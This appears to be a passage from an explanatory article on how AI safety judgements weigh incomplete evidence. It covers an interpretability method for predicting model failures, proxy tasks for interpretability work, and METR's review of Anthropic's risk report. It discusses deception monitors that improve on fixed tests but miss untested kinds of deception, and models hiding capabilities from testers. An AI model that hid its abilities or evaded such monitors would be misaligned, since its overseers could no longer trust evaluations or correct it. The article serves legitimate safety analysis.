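On two-step questions like the one about Orwell, Llama-3.2-3B did worse as interference increased. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by interference score, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.86. Predictions for single questions are less certain than this group correlation suggests. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. The score also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues think Qwen may have learned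 facts directly in Chinese, so it doesn't need to combine an English fact with a second language.

The method still requires testing the model on some combined questions, because the researchers used a tenth of them to choose which layer to read. It also predicts wrong answers rather than harmful ones. A model that writes a convincing phishing email has combined "bank" and "PIN" successfully, so low interference does not indicate safety. The method may be better at predicting harmful mistakes, such as an agent confusing two instructions and deleting the wrong files, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on agents.

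### How safety judgements treat this evidence

Apart from the forecasts for Claude, all of these results come from models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Companies have to decide whether to release much larger models, and no method yet lets them calculate the risk on every input, so they have to judge how far to trust incomplete evidence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to a similar problem by changing how it measures success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging the team's work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems the team cares about. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda stresses tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Researchers can then see when a method fails, as sparse autoencoders did at detecting harmful intent.

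But a proxy task is also a limited set of tested inputs. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. A monitor could keep improving on a fixed set of deception tests while getting no better at detecting a kind of deception the tests left out. Replacing the tests regularly would help, at least with kinds of deception someone has thought of.

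A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its later applications. This is a fair argument for continuing some basic research, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide this year whether a model is safe enough to release.

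Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives an example of such a decision. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, lists the report's three main concerns as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

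METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that is unable to carry out a complicated attack can't do it in response to any prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. Testers still have to establish that the model lacks the ability and isn't just hiding it. The argument from limited capability also gets weaker as models become more capable, and a company that can no longer rely on it will depend more on the monitoring that METR doubted.
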